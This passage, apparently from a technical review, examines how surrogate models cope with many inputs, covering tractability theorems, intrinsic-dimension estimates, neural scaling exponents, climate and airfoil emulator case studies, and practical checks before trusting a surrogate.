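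Coverage is easier to achieve within a few groups chosen in advance. The aerodynamics group could sort the held-back errors separately for thick and thin wings. However, splitting each of twenty inputs at its midpoint would create about a million groups, nearly all of them empty.

Assuming a Lipschitz constant L for f removes the impossibility, because f then cannot jump near the query. The assumption also leads back to the deterministic bound, L times the distance from the query to the nearest training point, which grows with dimension.

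Conformal coverage also fails if the queries come from a different population. For example, an optimiser tends to pick shapes for which the surrogate's prediction is too high.

### Ensembles

A popular way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty is to train several copies from different random starting weights and use the spread of their predictions as the standard deviation. This measures how much the networks disagree, so it underestimates their error when they all make the same mistake. For example, networks trained on Chang and colleagues' high-variation function with twenty inputs could agree closely near the centre and all be wrong there by about 0.4, because the training outputs barely reflect the cosine term.

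The best-known tests of ensembles away from their training data use image classifiers, not surrogates. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) found that every method's predicted probabilities became less reliable as test images were increasingly distorted, though those from ensembles generally remained the most reliable. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy and uncertainty estimates on such data. Disagreement between an ensemble's networks therefore seems to add little information about unfamiliar inputs beyond what one better model provides. Conformal prediction can still correct an ensemble's average coverage for queries like the held-back rows, but not for unfamiliar ones.

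## Real functions and data with fewer effective dimensions

The MNIST collection contains 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixel values. For infinitely smooth functions of 784 inputs, Novak and Woźniakowski's theorem implies that no method using fewer than 2³⁹² samples can guarantee a smaller error than predicting 0 everywhere. Yet neural networks trained on the 60,000 images correctly classify nearly all such digits, because the function that maps real images to digits is far from the hardest in that class.

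Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap (2026), in *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning*, argue that the curse of dimensionality does not depend on the approximation method. They split every method into two steps. The first computes N numbers from f, such as its values at N points, and the second turns those numbers into a surrogate. If the numbers depend continuously on f, and the user knows only that f has r derivatives of limited size, then reaching an accuracy of ε takes at least on the order of (1/ε)^(d/r) numbers, whatever the second step does. Replacing an RBF surrogate with a deep network changes only the second step, so it cannot lower this bound. If some network needs few samples for a whole class of functions, that class was not subject to the curse to begin with.

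Keeping the required sample size from growing exponentially with d therefore means assuming more about f or the inputs. Krieg and Ullrich survey assumptions that are strong enough to do this. They call a class of functions polynomially tractable if the required sample size is at most C · dˢ · (1/ε)ʳ for some constants C, s and r.

### Sums of functions of few inputs

Suppose f is a sum g₁(x₁) + … + g₂₀(x₂₀), in which each term depends on one input. An engineer can do one base run and then vary one input at a time, trying 409 settings of each, for a total of 8,181 runs. To predict f anywhere in the cube, the engineer adds the twenty separate changes to the base output. If L is 1, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, the error is at most 0.0012. For Lipschitz functions in general, no method can guarantee an error below 0.32 from a sample of about this size.

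Interactions between inputs quickly reduce this advantage. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, so 8,192 runs allow 43 per pair, enough for about six settings of each input. They also form 1,140 triples, which leaves only seven runs per triple and fewer than two settings of each input. Krieg and Ullrich report that sums of functions that each depend on m inputs are polynomially tractable for root-mean-square error, even if m grows in proportion to log d. The Rosenbrock function, on which surrogates did surprisingly well with forty inputs, is a sum of this kind with m = 2.

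### Inputs of declining importance

Often every input has some effect, but most effects are small. Weighted spaces express this by writing f as a sum of waves. Each wave has a whole-number frequency kᵢ along every input and a coefficient c(k) that gives its size. With weights 1 ≥ γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ … > 0, the assumption is

sum over all k of |c(k)|² · max(1, k₁²/γ₁) · … · max(1, k_d²/γ_d) ≤ 1.

If γᵢ is 0.0001, any wave that oscillates along input i has a coefficient of at most 0.01, so f can hardly vary in that direction.

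Krieg and Ullrich report polynomial tractability for root-mean-square error if the sum γ₁ + … + γ_d grows no faster than log d. This condition holds for γᵢ = 1/i. A general bound in their survey explains the logarithm. With 4n well-chosen samples, the error is at most 9 · √(W/n), where W for this class is the product of the factors 1 + (π²/3)γᵢ. W is at most e raised to 3.3 times the sum of the weights, so if the sum grows no faster than log d, W grows no faster than a power of d.

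With weights γᵢ = 1/i², W stays below 27 in every dimension. If all the weights are 1, W is about 4 × 10¹² with twenty inputs. But even with the weights 1/i², the bound for 8,192 samples is about 1.02, which exceeds the initial error of 1. The true error may be lower, but this theorem guarantees nothing useful for the fixed sample. A hundred times as much data would lower the bound to 0.10 in any dimension.

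### Limited frequencies, products and symmetry

Another assumption limits the sum of the absolute values |c(k)| instead of weighting the inputs. Under related assumptions, Barron showed that a network with N neurons can reach an error of order 1/√N in any dimension. Mhaskar and colleagues consider it misleading to say such results overcome the curse, because they show only that a good network exists, not how to find it from samples of f. Krieg and Ullrich supply part of the missing step by showing that a polynomial number of samples is enough for Lipschitz functions whose coefficients have absolute values that sum to at most 1, when error is measured as a root mean square. However, the known algorithm works with at least 2ᵈ candidate waves, too many to compute with when d is large.

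Products of one-input functions can also be easy to learn. If f(x) = f₁(x₁) · … · f_d(x_d) and the engineer has found one point where f is not zero, varying one input at a time from there determines every factor up to a constant. Chang and colleagues' sweep included a function of this form, the product of twenty cosines that general-purpose surrogates missed.

Krieg and Ullrich report polynomial tractability, even for the largest error, when each factor lies between −1 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1. The limit on the slope matters because a factor with a slope of 2 can be zero on half of its interval and still reach 1 at the other end. A product of twenty such factors can be zero on all but a millionth of the cube, and finding the remaining part may take a million samples.

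Symmetry also helps. If swapping any two inputs leaves f unchanged, one run with twenty different input values gives the output at 20! points, or about 2 × 10¹⁸. But these points are all rearrangements of one another, so the run still covers only one combination of values.

### Functions of a few combinations of inputs

A function may depend on all twenty inputs but only through one linear combination of them, so that f(x) = g(a · x) for some vector a. Every gradient of f is then a multiple of a, so a single nonzero gradient gives the direction of a. The engineer then has to learn only the one-variable function g.

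The active subspace method extends this idea to several combinations and to functions that have the structure only approximately. Holodnak, Ipsen and Smith, in *Accuracy of Response Surfaces over Active Subspaces Computed with Random Sampling*, start from the matrix

E = average over the inputs of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ,

where ∇f is the gradient. If v is an eigenvector of E with length 1, its eigenvalue λ is the mean squared slope of f along v. The user computes gradients at random inputs, makes them the columns of a matrix, and finds its singular vectors, which approximate the eigenvectors of E. If the eigenvalues drop sharply after the k-th, the first k directions form the active subspace, and the user fits a surrogate with only k inputs. The best possible function of those k inputs has a mean squared error of at most a constant times the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

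Holodnak and colleagues cite earlier work on two functions that describe manufacturing errors in airfoils. Both functions depend on twenty variables, but one combination of these variables was enough to approximate them. In their own test problem, Holodnak and colleagues reduced 3,495 variables to ten.

They also prove a bound on the number of gradients that does not contain d explicitly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the computed subspace is close to the true one if the number of gradients is at least

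(8/3) · L²/(λ₁ε²) · ln( (4/δ) · (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/λ₁ ).

The sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces is then at most 4λ₁ε/(λ_k − λ_{k+1}). For one direction (k = 1), suppose that L² is 4λ₁, λ₂ is a tenth of λ₁, and all the eigenvalues add up to 2λ₁. This formula then requires about 107,000 gradients to keep the sine below 0.1 with 95% probability. Their algorithm uses no more gradients than there are inputs, so the theorem is much more useful for showing that d need not matter than for deciding how many gradients to compute.

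A simulation that returns only its output must be run 21 times to estimate one gradient in twenty dimensions. At that rate, 8,192 runs provide 390 gradients if they are planned for this purpose, but the scattered rows of an existing table contain no gradients.

The matrix E is also an average, so it can miss a direction that matters only in a small region. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* gives an example on the unit ball. Suppose f(x) = g(a·x), where a has length 1 and g is zero up to ½ and then rises smoothly to 1. On the surface of the ball, f is nonzero only in a cap around a, which covers about 1% of the surface in twenty dimensions and about one twenty-millionth in a hundred. Exponentially many separate caps fit on the surface, so any method needs exponentially many samples to tell whether f is zero everywhere or nonzero in one of them. Knowing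 that f depends on a single linear combination of the inputs is therefore not enough to avoid the curse. The paper's algorithms also require a lower limit on the eigenvalues of a matrix like E, and a vector a in which a few entries dominate.

### Compositions of simple functions

A function of many inputs can also be built up in stages from functions of few inputs. Mhaskar and colleagues give an example with five inputs, built from five functions of two variables and two functions of three. If all of them are Lipschitz and the accuracy is one tenth, each two-variable function takes 100 samples and each three-variable function takes 1,000, ignoring constants, compared with 100,000 for a general function of five variables. (The paper inverts the exponents in this example, but its general formula gives these numbers.) A deep network with the same arrangement of stages can take advantage of this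 reduction, but a network with one hidden layer can't.

The count assumes samples of each component's inputs and outputs. A simulation table usually contains only the final output, so the intermediate functions have to be inferred. The final output may not determine them, because the same function can have several decompositions. For this reason, Mhaskar and colleagues do not consider it meaningful to ask whether a function is compositional. Every function that a computer can calculate is a composition of simple steps, so it is more useful to ask whether a particular arrangement of easy-to-learn components fits the function.

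### Data on a low-dimensional set

So far the structure has been in f, but it can also be in the inputs. For example, 1,000 photographs of one object on a turntable could be taken at equal steps through a full turn. Each photograph may have 784 pixels, but the angle alone determines every pixel value. Any new photograph of the turning object is within 0.18 degrees of one in the sample, so the data are dense in angle even though the pixel space is almost empty.

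The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on such a smooth set, whose intrinsic dimension is far smaller than the number of inputs. *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that deep ReLU networks can adapt to this structure even when the set is not specified in advance. If the data are exactly or approximately low-dimensional, the rate at which the error falls can avoid its exponential dependence on the number of inputs. The bounds still contain constants that can depend on that number, exponentially in some proofs and polynomially in others. With n fixed, a large constant can cancel the benefit of a good rate.

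Simulations with evenly spread inputs lack this advantage, so only structure in the lift-to-drag ratio itself can help there. Data on existing wings are more likely to lie near a set with fewer dimensions, because engineers tend to build similar shapes.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension

The two-nearest-neighbour method, or TwoNN, estimates intrinsic dimension from distances alone. For each data point, the user finds the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, and computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. Suppose the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. It lies within r₂/m of the centre with probability 1/mᵈ, because that is the smaller ball's share of the volume. Therefore

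probability that μ exceeds m = m^(−d).

Half the ratios exceed 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and 1.04 in twenty. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the dimension d is the number of ratios divided by the sum of their natural logarithms. For example, the logarithms of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 add up to 1.64, so the estimate is 5/1.64, or about 3. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) instead fits a straight line to the distribution of the ratios.

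With 10,000 points the random error of the estimate is only about 1%, but the bias can be much larger. In a small, high-dimensional sample, neighbours are so far apart that the density is not constant between them. With 8,192 random points in the twenty-dimensional unit cube, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.9 away, and the ball that reaches it extends outside the cube on many sides. The number of points in the ball therefore grows more slowly with the radius than r²⁰. By an approximate calculation, TwoNN would estimate about 17 dimensions for this sample and about 16 with 500 points. For 8,192 points in a hundred dimensions, it would estimate about 55. Sharma and Kaplan found the method fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually too low beyond that.

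They applied it to the numbers a trained network computes in its last hidden layer, since that layer should keep only what matters for the task. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, they quote an earlier estimate of about 8 dimensions from a strong image classifier. For a small version of the language model GPT-2, they measured more than 90 dimensions using one position from each of 10,000 texts. Given the bias, the true value could be much higher. They found only about 7 when they used the 1,024 positions within a single text. Language data may therefore have no single intrinsic dimension, since the result depends on whether neighbours come from the same text or different ones.

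An estimator can also return a number when the intrinsic dimension is undefined. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The exact solution is a set of separate points related by symmetry, not a sample from a smooth surface, so it has no defined intrinsic dimension. After a small perturbation, the estimate still looks plausible.

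### Scaling exponents

If intrinsic dimension controls how hard a problem is, it should also control how fast the error falls with more data or a larger model. Sharma and Kaplan derived a specific prediction in 2020. A ReLU network with N parameters can divide a d-dimensional set into about N pieces, each of width s = N^(−1/d), and fit a linear function on each. For a smooth f the error on a piece is of order s², so the squared error falls like s⁴, or

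loss ∝ N^(−4/d).

Applying the same argument to the typical spacing between n training points gives a rate of n^(−4/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. This is the square of the worst-case rate for functions with two bounded derivatives, with d replacing the number of inputs. Simpler functions can be learned faster, so the decay exponent is at least 4/d.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction about model size by training small networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. Four divided by the measured exponent closely matched the dimension estimated by TwoNN. In another test, the teacher was the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six others. The data had about nine dimensions, but the exponent was close to the exponent for six dimensions, because the network could learn the two functions separately. Structure in f can therefore make a problem easier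 than the dimension of the data suggests. For GPT-type language models, an exponent of 0.076 corresponds to a dimension of 53, well below the measured 90. This is consistent with the formula giving a lower limit on the exponent, but it doesn't confirm the formula itself.

A stronger test needs data whose dimension is known without having to be estimated. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues, 2026) uses such data from particle physics. Its surrogate models predict a quantity that determines how likely a collision is to have a given outcome. If a collision produces m particles, conservation laws leave exactly 3m − 4 free variables. The table shows how fast the squared error fell as the number of training points grew, for collisions that produce a Z boson and one to four gluons.

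| Gluons | Intrinsic dimension d | Predicted lower limit, 4/d | Measured exponent | Measured exponent times d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 8.4 |

The exponent falls as the dimension rises but stays above the limit of 4/d. If it equaled 4/d, the last column would be 4 in every row. The higher values suggest that the networks use more smoothness than the piecewise linear argument assumes.

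For one collision type in the study, involving a W and a Z boson with d = 2, the exponent was 1.72, below the lower limit of 2. Bahl and colleagues suggest that sharp features near certain scattering angles are responsible, since a linear fit is poor there.

The gap between the lower limit 4/d and the measured exponent affects estimates of how much data a surrogate needs. For a process with d = 8, extrapolating from two small surrogates, trained on 100 and about 320 points, correctly predicted that a loss of 0.001 would take 17,000 points. Extrapolating with 4/d as the exponent would have given 560,000.

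Other recent work casts doubt on whether dimension alone sets the exponent. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) found that the exponent for data changed with network depth and tended to increase with network size. For language models, researchers disagree even about how to convert an exponent into a dimension. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/d instead of 4/d, so the exponent of 0.076 implies 26 dimensions. The paper attributes that exponent partly to insufficient training data and prefers a later measurement from the Chinchilla study, which implies about 5.7. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) defends Sharma and Kaplan's account but considers the Chinchilla exponent irrelevant for today's large datasets. Estimates of the dimension range from about 6 to 53, which is too wide a range to determine how many samples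 a language task needs.

Rival theories explain the same power laws without geometry. In one, they arise because some patterns in data are common and most are rare. If the pattern of rank k occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1, a sample of size n contains most patterns up to a rank of about n^(1/α), and the rest have a combined frequency proportional to n^(−(α−1)/α). If the model fails only on patterns missing from the sample, its loss falls at that same rate. In *Effective Frontiers* (2026), measured exponents differ from (α−1)/α by 0.015 on average across five values of α from 1.3 to 2.1.

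In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for data from two measured properties of text, with no adjustable parameters. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens (words or parts of words) weakens with the distance between them. The second is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the preceding context gets longer. The predictions closely matched training runs of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two collections of text. This is more direct evidence about language than there is for the dimension account, since GPT-2's measured dimension did not predict its exponent.

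*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that general features of the models and their targets determine the exponents, while details of the data change only the constants in front. If this is correct, an exponent gives no information about intrinsic dimension. The explanation based on dimension is most convincing for problems like the physics surrogates, where f is smooth and the number of free variables is known.

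### Learning the structure from the same sample

Most of the favourable theorems assume that the user knows the structure. The aerodynamics group may suspect that a few shape parameters dominate without knowing which ones, and it has only the same 8,192 rows to find out. For weighted spaces, Krieg and Ullrich report that polynomial tractability holds under the same condition on the weights even when the order of importance is unknown. However, the known method is again the one that computes with at least 2ᵈ waves, which is about 10³⁰ for a hundred inputs. Whether any method can combine a small sample with a practical running time is an open question. An unknown direction can be harder still, because the sample may contain no information about it, as the caps on the sphere show.

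A wrong assumption about structure can also do well on held-back data. If f is a sum of one-input functions plus a narrow peak where five inputs are all high, an additive surrogate may predict nearly every held-back row well. The group can use those rows to estimate how much error the assumption adds on average, but they are unlikely to reveal the peak. If the group tries hundreds of structures and keeps the one with the lowest held-back error, that figure underestimates the error on new data, and the group needs another set of rows for a fair estimate.

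Low-dimensional data create a different problem. Suppose a table has two inputs that are equal in every row and an output that is twice their common value. The functions x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) all match every row exactly, including held-back rows. At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, their values are 1.1, 1.2 and 11.2. More rows of the same kind would not help to choose between them, because the inputs would still never differ.

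A surrogate trained on existing wings has the same weakness in every direction in which those wings do not vary. Its error may be small for another conventional wing, but an optimiser can try combinations of parameters that no existing wing has. A learned encoding of airfoil shapes can keep the search close to the data, but then the search can't find a better wing that lies elsewhere.

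## Surrogates of real systems and what to check before relying on one

Climate scientists face the aerodynamics group's problem on a larger scale. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran the Community Atmosphere Model, a climate simulation, 1,154 times with different values of 21 uncertain parameters. Each run took several days on a supercomputer. The output was the Earth's upward infrared radiation, averaged over the globe and over ten simulated years. Regier and Stark (2013), in *Mini-Minimax Uncertainty Quantification for Emulators*, asked how accurately anyone could predict this output for untried parameter values. ("Emulator" is another word for surrogate.)

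### A climate model with 21 parameters

Regier and Stark start from the two envelopes that limit f(q) for a given Lipschitz constant L. Nobody knows L for the climate model, so they use L̂, the steepest slope between any two runs, which is usually too low. In one of their tests, which used an eight-input formula for water flow through a borehole, L was at least 944, but 1,000 well-spread points gave an L̂ of 367. Placing the points in tight clusters raised L̂ to 576.

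Underestimating L does no harm here, because Regier and Stark want a lower limit on the error. L is at least L̂, so the true gap between the envelopes is at least as wide as the gap computed with L̂. No method can therefore guarantee an error at q smaller than half the computed gap, even if the simulation is no steeper than the runs require. They call this half-gap the mini-minimax uncertainty.

They scaled every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and measured distance by the largest difference in any single parameter. This gave an L̂ of 34.68. The uncertainty was greatest at one corner of the cube, where it reached 20.95 watts per square metre, and the runs are consistent with any output there from 211.9 to 253.8.

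A single run at the centre, with its output used as the prediction everywhere, guarantees an error of at most L/2, or 17.34 if L equals L̂. This is a stronger guarantee than the 1,154 runs provide. The same is true for larger L. Doubling L at least doubles the uncertainty, because the recorded differences between runs are then a smaller fraction of the differences L permits. The maximum uncertainty is therefore at least 0.60 · L for every possible L, compared with 0.50 · L for the single run.

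The finding has two causes. One is that the cube has about 2.1 million corners, and each run can lie less than 0.5 from at most one of them. With 1,154 runs, nearly every corner is therefore at least 0.5 from every run, and if all the outputs were equal, the uncertainty there would be at least L/2. The same argument raises the lower limit given in an earlier section for the largest gap with 8,192 points and twenty inputs. Comparing volumes put that limit at 0.32, but on an ordinary cube the corners raise it to 0.5.

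The second cause is that the design happens to have no run exactly at the centre. Adding one would reduce the maximum to at most L/2, which is 17.34 if L stays at 34.68. The value at the worst corner would be exactly 17.34 unless the new output differed by more than 3.6 from 232.8, the middle of the permitted range.

Using 10,000 random points, Regier and Stark conclude with 95% confidence that the uncertainty exceeds 12.4 over at least half of the cube, so it is not confined to the corners.

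Having 21 inputs does not by itself make the uncertainty this large. Regier and Stark also consider a function f equal to a point's distance from the centre of a 21-dimensional cube, again measured by the largest difference. They sample it at the centre, where it is 0, and at the centres of the 42 faces, where it is 0.5. L and L̂ are both 1. Every point is within 0.5 of the centre, so f is at most 0.5. Every point is also within 0.5 of some face centre, so f is at least 0. Predicting 0.25 therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.25, half of what one run would guarantee. The 43 points help because their outputs differ as much as L allows.

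### What the climate surrogates got wrong in practice

Regier and Stark also fitted two ordinary surrogates to 110 of the climate runs and tested them on 1,043 others. A Gaussian process had a mean error of 1.03 and a largest error of 6.73. Multivariate adaptive regression splines, which add up simple bent functions of the inputs, had a mean error of 1.59 and a largest error of 6.21.

These errors are far below 20.95 but don't contradict it, because 20.95 is a maximum over all functions that match the runs and are no steeper than L̂. The climate model is only one of those functions.

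Regier and Stark answer that the test runs all lie far from many of the corners, so the error could be much larger there, and only more runs could show whether it is. They are right, but whether this matters depends on how the surrogate is used. A scientist who wants the average output over plausible parameter values hardly needs a surrogate, since random runs estimate an average directly. Someone searching for combinations of extreme values that produce an unusual climate would be relying on the surrogate in the very regions where it wasn't tested.

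The disagreement depends on what else a scientist knows about the model. If its parameters interact only weakly, the steep functions behind the figure of 20.95 are implausible. Regier and Stark accept that such conditions would reduce the uncertainty, but warn that they are hard to verify in a simulation too complicated to analyse. They also say that a large value of their measure means the runs alone don't determine the function well, but a small value is reassuring only if the function is no steeper between the runs than it appeared to be.

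### Lift-to-drag ratios from images

Chang and colleagues tested their surrogates on real airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. They used a public collection of about 1,600 airfoils, with an image and a lift-to-drag ratio for each. Every pixel is 0 on the airfoil and 1 in the air around it. An image has far too many pixels to feed directly into an interpolating surrogate, so they first trained an autoencoder, a neural network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the image from the code. The surrogates then predicted the lift-to-drag ratio from the code. The code is meant to capture the few coordinates that describe where the data lie, as discussed in the previous section.

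They used 5,553 images for training, 616 for validation and 668 for a final test, and compared codes of 2, 4, 6 and 8 numbers. With two numbers, the validation error was several times higher than with the longer codes and did not fall as they added training data. The Delaunay bound also failed badly, because it tended to be smaller where the error was larger. With four, six or eight numbers, more data reduced the error, and every validation error was within its Delaunay bound. But as the code got longer, the bound became looser and more validation points fell outside the convex hull of the training codes. They therefore chose four, the shortest code for which the bounds held.

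On the validation images, the relative error with this code was around 0.01, or 1%. On the test images it was around 0.2.

| Surrogate, four-number code | Test error | Average bound | Test error inside the hull | Average bound inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaunay | 0.21 | 20.04 | 0.20 | 20.77 |
| Thin-plate RBF | 0.23 | 12.87 | 0.18 | 6.08 |
| Gaussian process | 17.38 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
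| Neural network | 0.21 | none | 0.19 | none |

The test images were clearly different from the others. The hull of the training codes contained 98% of the validation points but only 46% of the test points. With codes of six or eight numbers, every test point was far outside the hull. The extra numbers probably recorded differences between the test and training images that the four-number code discarded.

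Extrapolation explains little of the increase in error, though. The Delaunay error was 0.20 for test points inside the hull, which implies about 0.22 for those outside. Even inside the hull, the error was about twenty times that on the validation set.

One possible reason is how the images were split between training and validation. There are more than four images per airfoil, apparently at different angles to the airflow. If the validation images were chosen at random, most of them showed an airfoil that the encoder had been trained on at another angle. The paper's examples fit this explanation, since the validation images closely resemble some of the training images used for each prediction.

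The Gaussian process failed differently. Its error inside the hull was normal, so its error outside must have averaged about 32, or 3,200%. A prediction that reverted to the mean of the training outputs would be unlikely to be that far off. The fitted length scale was probably so long that the surrogate predicted extreme values outside the data. Such a long length scale would also explain the reported bound of 0.01.

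### How a poor encoding deceives a later bound

Chang and colleagues found that many individual errors on the test images exceeded their Delaunay bounds, even though the average bound was about a hundred times the average error. A few very large bounds can raise the average, and the violations occurred where the bound was close to zero.

Such violations are possible because the bound covers only the second of two steps. Let z be the code of an image x, let g(z) be the best possible prediction from the code alone, and let s(z) be the surrogate's prediction. Then

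|f(x) − s(z)| ≤ |f(x) − g(z)| + |g(z) − s(z)|.

The Delaunay bound limits the last term, the error of interpolating between codes. The term before it is the information the encoder has lost, which no calculation on the codes can detect.

Suppose a new wing has a lift-to-drag ratio of 20, but the encoder gives it almost the same code as a training wing with a ratio of 50. Because the two codes are so close, any error bound based on the distance between them is near zero. But the surrogate predicts a ratio of about 50, an error of about 30.

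Chang and colleagues show a test image like this. The image that the decoder rebuilt from its code looked almost nothing like the original but closely matched many of the training images, so the bound was low despite the high error. They attribute the misleadingly low bound to the poor encoding. For the test set as a whole, adding 0.2 to every relative bound made the Delaunay bounds consistent with the errors again, which suggests that the encoder's contribution was about that size. But this correction required the true outputs, so it wouldn't be available for a new design.

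### Checking a surrogate before using it

Jakeman and colleagues give 16 recommendations for surrogates and other learned models in science, most of them adapted from older practice in engineering simulation. They use "validation" more strictly than the airfoil study does, to mean comparing predictions with independent observations of the physical system, such as wind-tunnel measurements. Agreement with held-back simulations doesn't show that the simulations describe a real wing. The checks below test only whether the surrogate agrees with the simulation.

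The easiest check is to compare the surrogate with a trivial predictor, and Regier and Stark's distance function shows why this matters. They fitted a Gaussian process to the 43 points and tested it on 100,000 random points in the cube. Its mean error was 0.02 on a function that runs from 0 to 0.5, but by calculation, always predicting the mean of the 43 training outputs has a mean error of only 0.016. This constant prediction does well because nearly all random points in 21 dimensions have at least one input close to 0 or 1, so their outputs are nearly all close to 0.5. The Gaussian process had learned essentially nothing, which could not be seen from its test error alone.

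Dividing errors by the average output can conceal the same failure. In the climate study, 4% of the typical output is about 9 watts per square metre, more than the largest error of either surrogate in the tests. Dividing by the standard deviation of the outputs avoids this problem. Neither the climate study nor the airfoil study reports the trivial predictor's error, so it is hard to judge how useful an error of 1.03 or 0.2 is.

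Linear regression is a worthwhile second comparison, since a fixed sample in high dimension may be too small to fit much more than a simple polynomial. Jakeman and colleagues recommend comparing different kinds of models, because beating other neural networks is little evidence that a neural network was needed. They cite a survey by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning had outperformed standard methods for equations of fluid flow, 79% of which had compared against a weak standard method.

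A second check is to measure how far each query is from the training data. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) trained an ensemble of neural networks on eight-input wing simulations from a database of 150,000. They computed each query's average distance to its 20 nearest training points. On test wings like those in the training data, the error was 0.022 of a standard deviation. On 12,000 wings with extreme shapes or flight conditions, it was 0.060, and more than half of these wings were farther from the training data than 95% of the ordinary ones.

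Their intervals degraded more than their predictions did. They used conformal intervals meant to contain all 14 outputs of interest at once in 95% of cases. The intervals contained all 14 for 94.7% of the ordinary wings but only 73.8% of the extreme ones. Setting the width separately for near and distant queries raised coverage for the extreme wings to 91.1% but made the intervals about 55% wider.

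This check becomes less informative as the number of inputs rises, because distances between points become more similar. Fath Lipaei and colleagues had the equivalent of more than four points per axis, whereas 8,192 points across twenty inputs are equivalent to only 1.6. At that lower density, nearly every query is far from the data, so a limit based on ordinary queries will reject few of them. If the surrogate works on codes, inputs that differ greatly can still have codes that are close together.

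The group can plot the error against the size of the training sample without running new simulations. It can fit the surrogate to an eighth, a quarter, a half and then all of its training rows, and test each version on the same held-back rows. Jakeman and colleagues advise doing this even when no theory predicts how fast a model's error should fall, because a single test error does not show how more data would change the error. They also recommend repeating the fit with different training samples and random starting weights, since a difference between two points on the curve may be due to chance.

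In the airfoil study, a flat curve showed that the two-number code was inadequate. But a flat curve can also mean that the model is too small for the data, as in Chahrour and Wells' results at low dimension, or that the sample is on one of the long plateaus that kernel theory predicts. A larger model helps only if the model is too small, and a better encoding only if the encoding is inadequate, so trying both is the practical way to find out which explanation applies. A falling curve doesn't prove that the model is accurate. The validation error with the four-number code also fell with more training data, but the code then did badly on the test images.

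That failure shows the main limitation of held-out error, which applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the held-back rows. Jakeman and colleagues recommend stating separately the conditions under which a model was tested and those under which people will use it. One of their examples is a model of a Greenland glacier that was trained on recent conditions but has to predict ice loss by 2100.

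The aerodynamics group can choose a test set that imitates the change it expects. If it wants predictions for new families of wings, it should hold back whole families instead of random rows. If it will use thicker wings than any in the table, it can train on the thinner half of the table and test on the thicker half. The resulting error doesn't guarantee accuracy on future wings, but it is more relevant to them than the error on random rows.

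Even a test on the right population can miss a larger error in a small region. For the distance function, the Gaussian process's largest error at the 100,000 random points was 0.23. Regier and Stark then searched along the diagonal of the cube and found an error of 0.38 at the point where every input is 0.6. Points at least that close to the centre fill only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the cube, so random testing had almost no chance of finding one.

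An encoder needs its own test, and the simplest is to rebuild each new image from its code and compare it with the original. This requires no lift-to-drag ratios, so the group can do it for a wing that nobody has simulated. In the examples that Chang and colleagues show, the rebuilt images were accurate for the validation set and visibly poor for the test set.

A good reconstruction is not enough, however, because the autoencoder learned to reproduce pixels, and a change of a few pixels at the front edge of a wing may affect the airflow more than a larger change elsewhere. The group can also look for pairs of rows with nearly equal codes but very different ratios. No surrogate that uses only the codes can predict both ratios in such a pair well.

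### Why an optimiser finds the errors

Every check so far treats the queries as given, but a designer usually wants the best wing, and an optimiser searching for it chooses queries by their predicted values. Selecting the highest predicted ratio favours both good shapes and shapes whose ratio the surrogate overestimates.

Suppose that 100 candidate shapes all have the same true ratio, and that the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The selected shape is then the one with the largest error, which averages 2.5σ for 100 candidates and 4.9σ for a million. Although the surrogate is unbiased for a random shape, it is badly biased for the selected one, and searching more candidates increases that bias.

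More inputs make the problem worse. Suppose that near the current design, the true ratio rises by 1 per unit of distance in its steepest direction, and that the surrogate's slope along each input is too high or too low by 0.25, at random. In a random direction, the predicted change is typically wrong by 0.25 per unit of distance. But an optimiser follows the surrogate's steepest direction, where the errors from all the inputs add up. With three inputs, the surrogate typically predicts a gain of 1.09 per unit of distance, and the true gain is 0.92. With twenty inputs, the predicted gain is 1.5 and the true gain is 0.67. A test in random directions would measure the same typical error in both cases.

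Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a surrogate can have an R² as close to 1 as desired and still select the worst candidate available. They also show why testing the surrogate on random candidates is not enough. If it seriously overestimates 1% of candidates, selecting the best of 100 can pick one of these up to 63% of the time, and selecting the best of 1,000 can do so almost every time.

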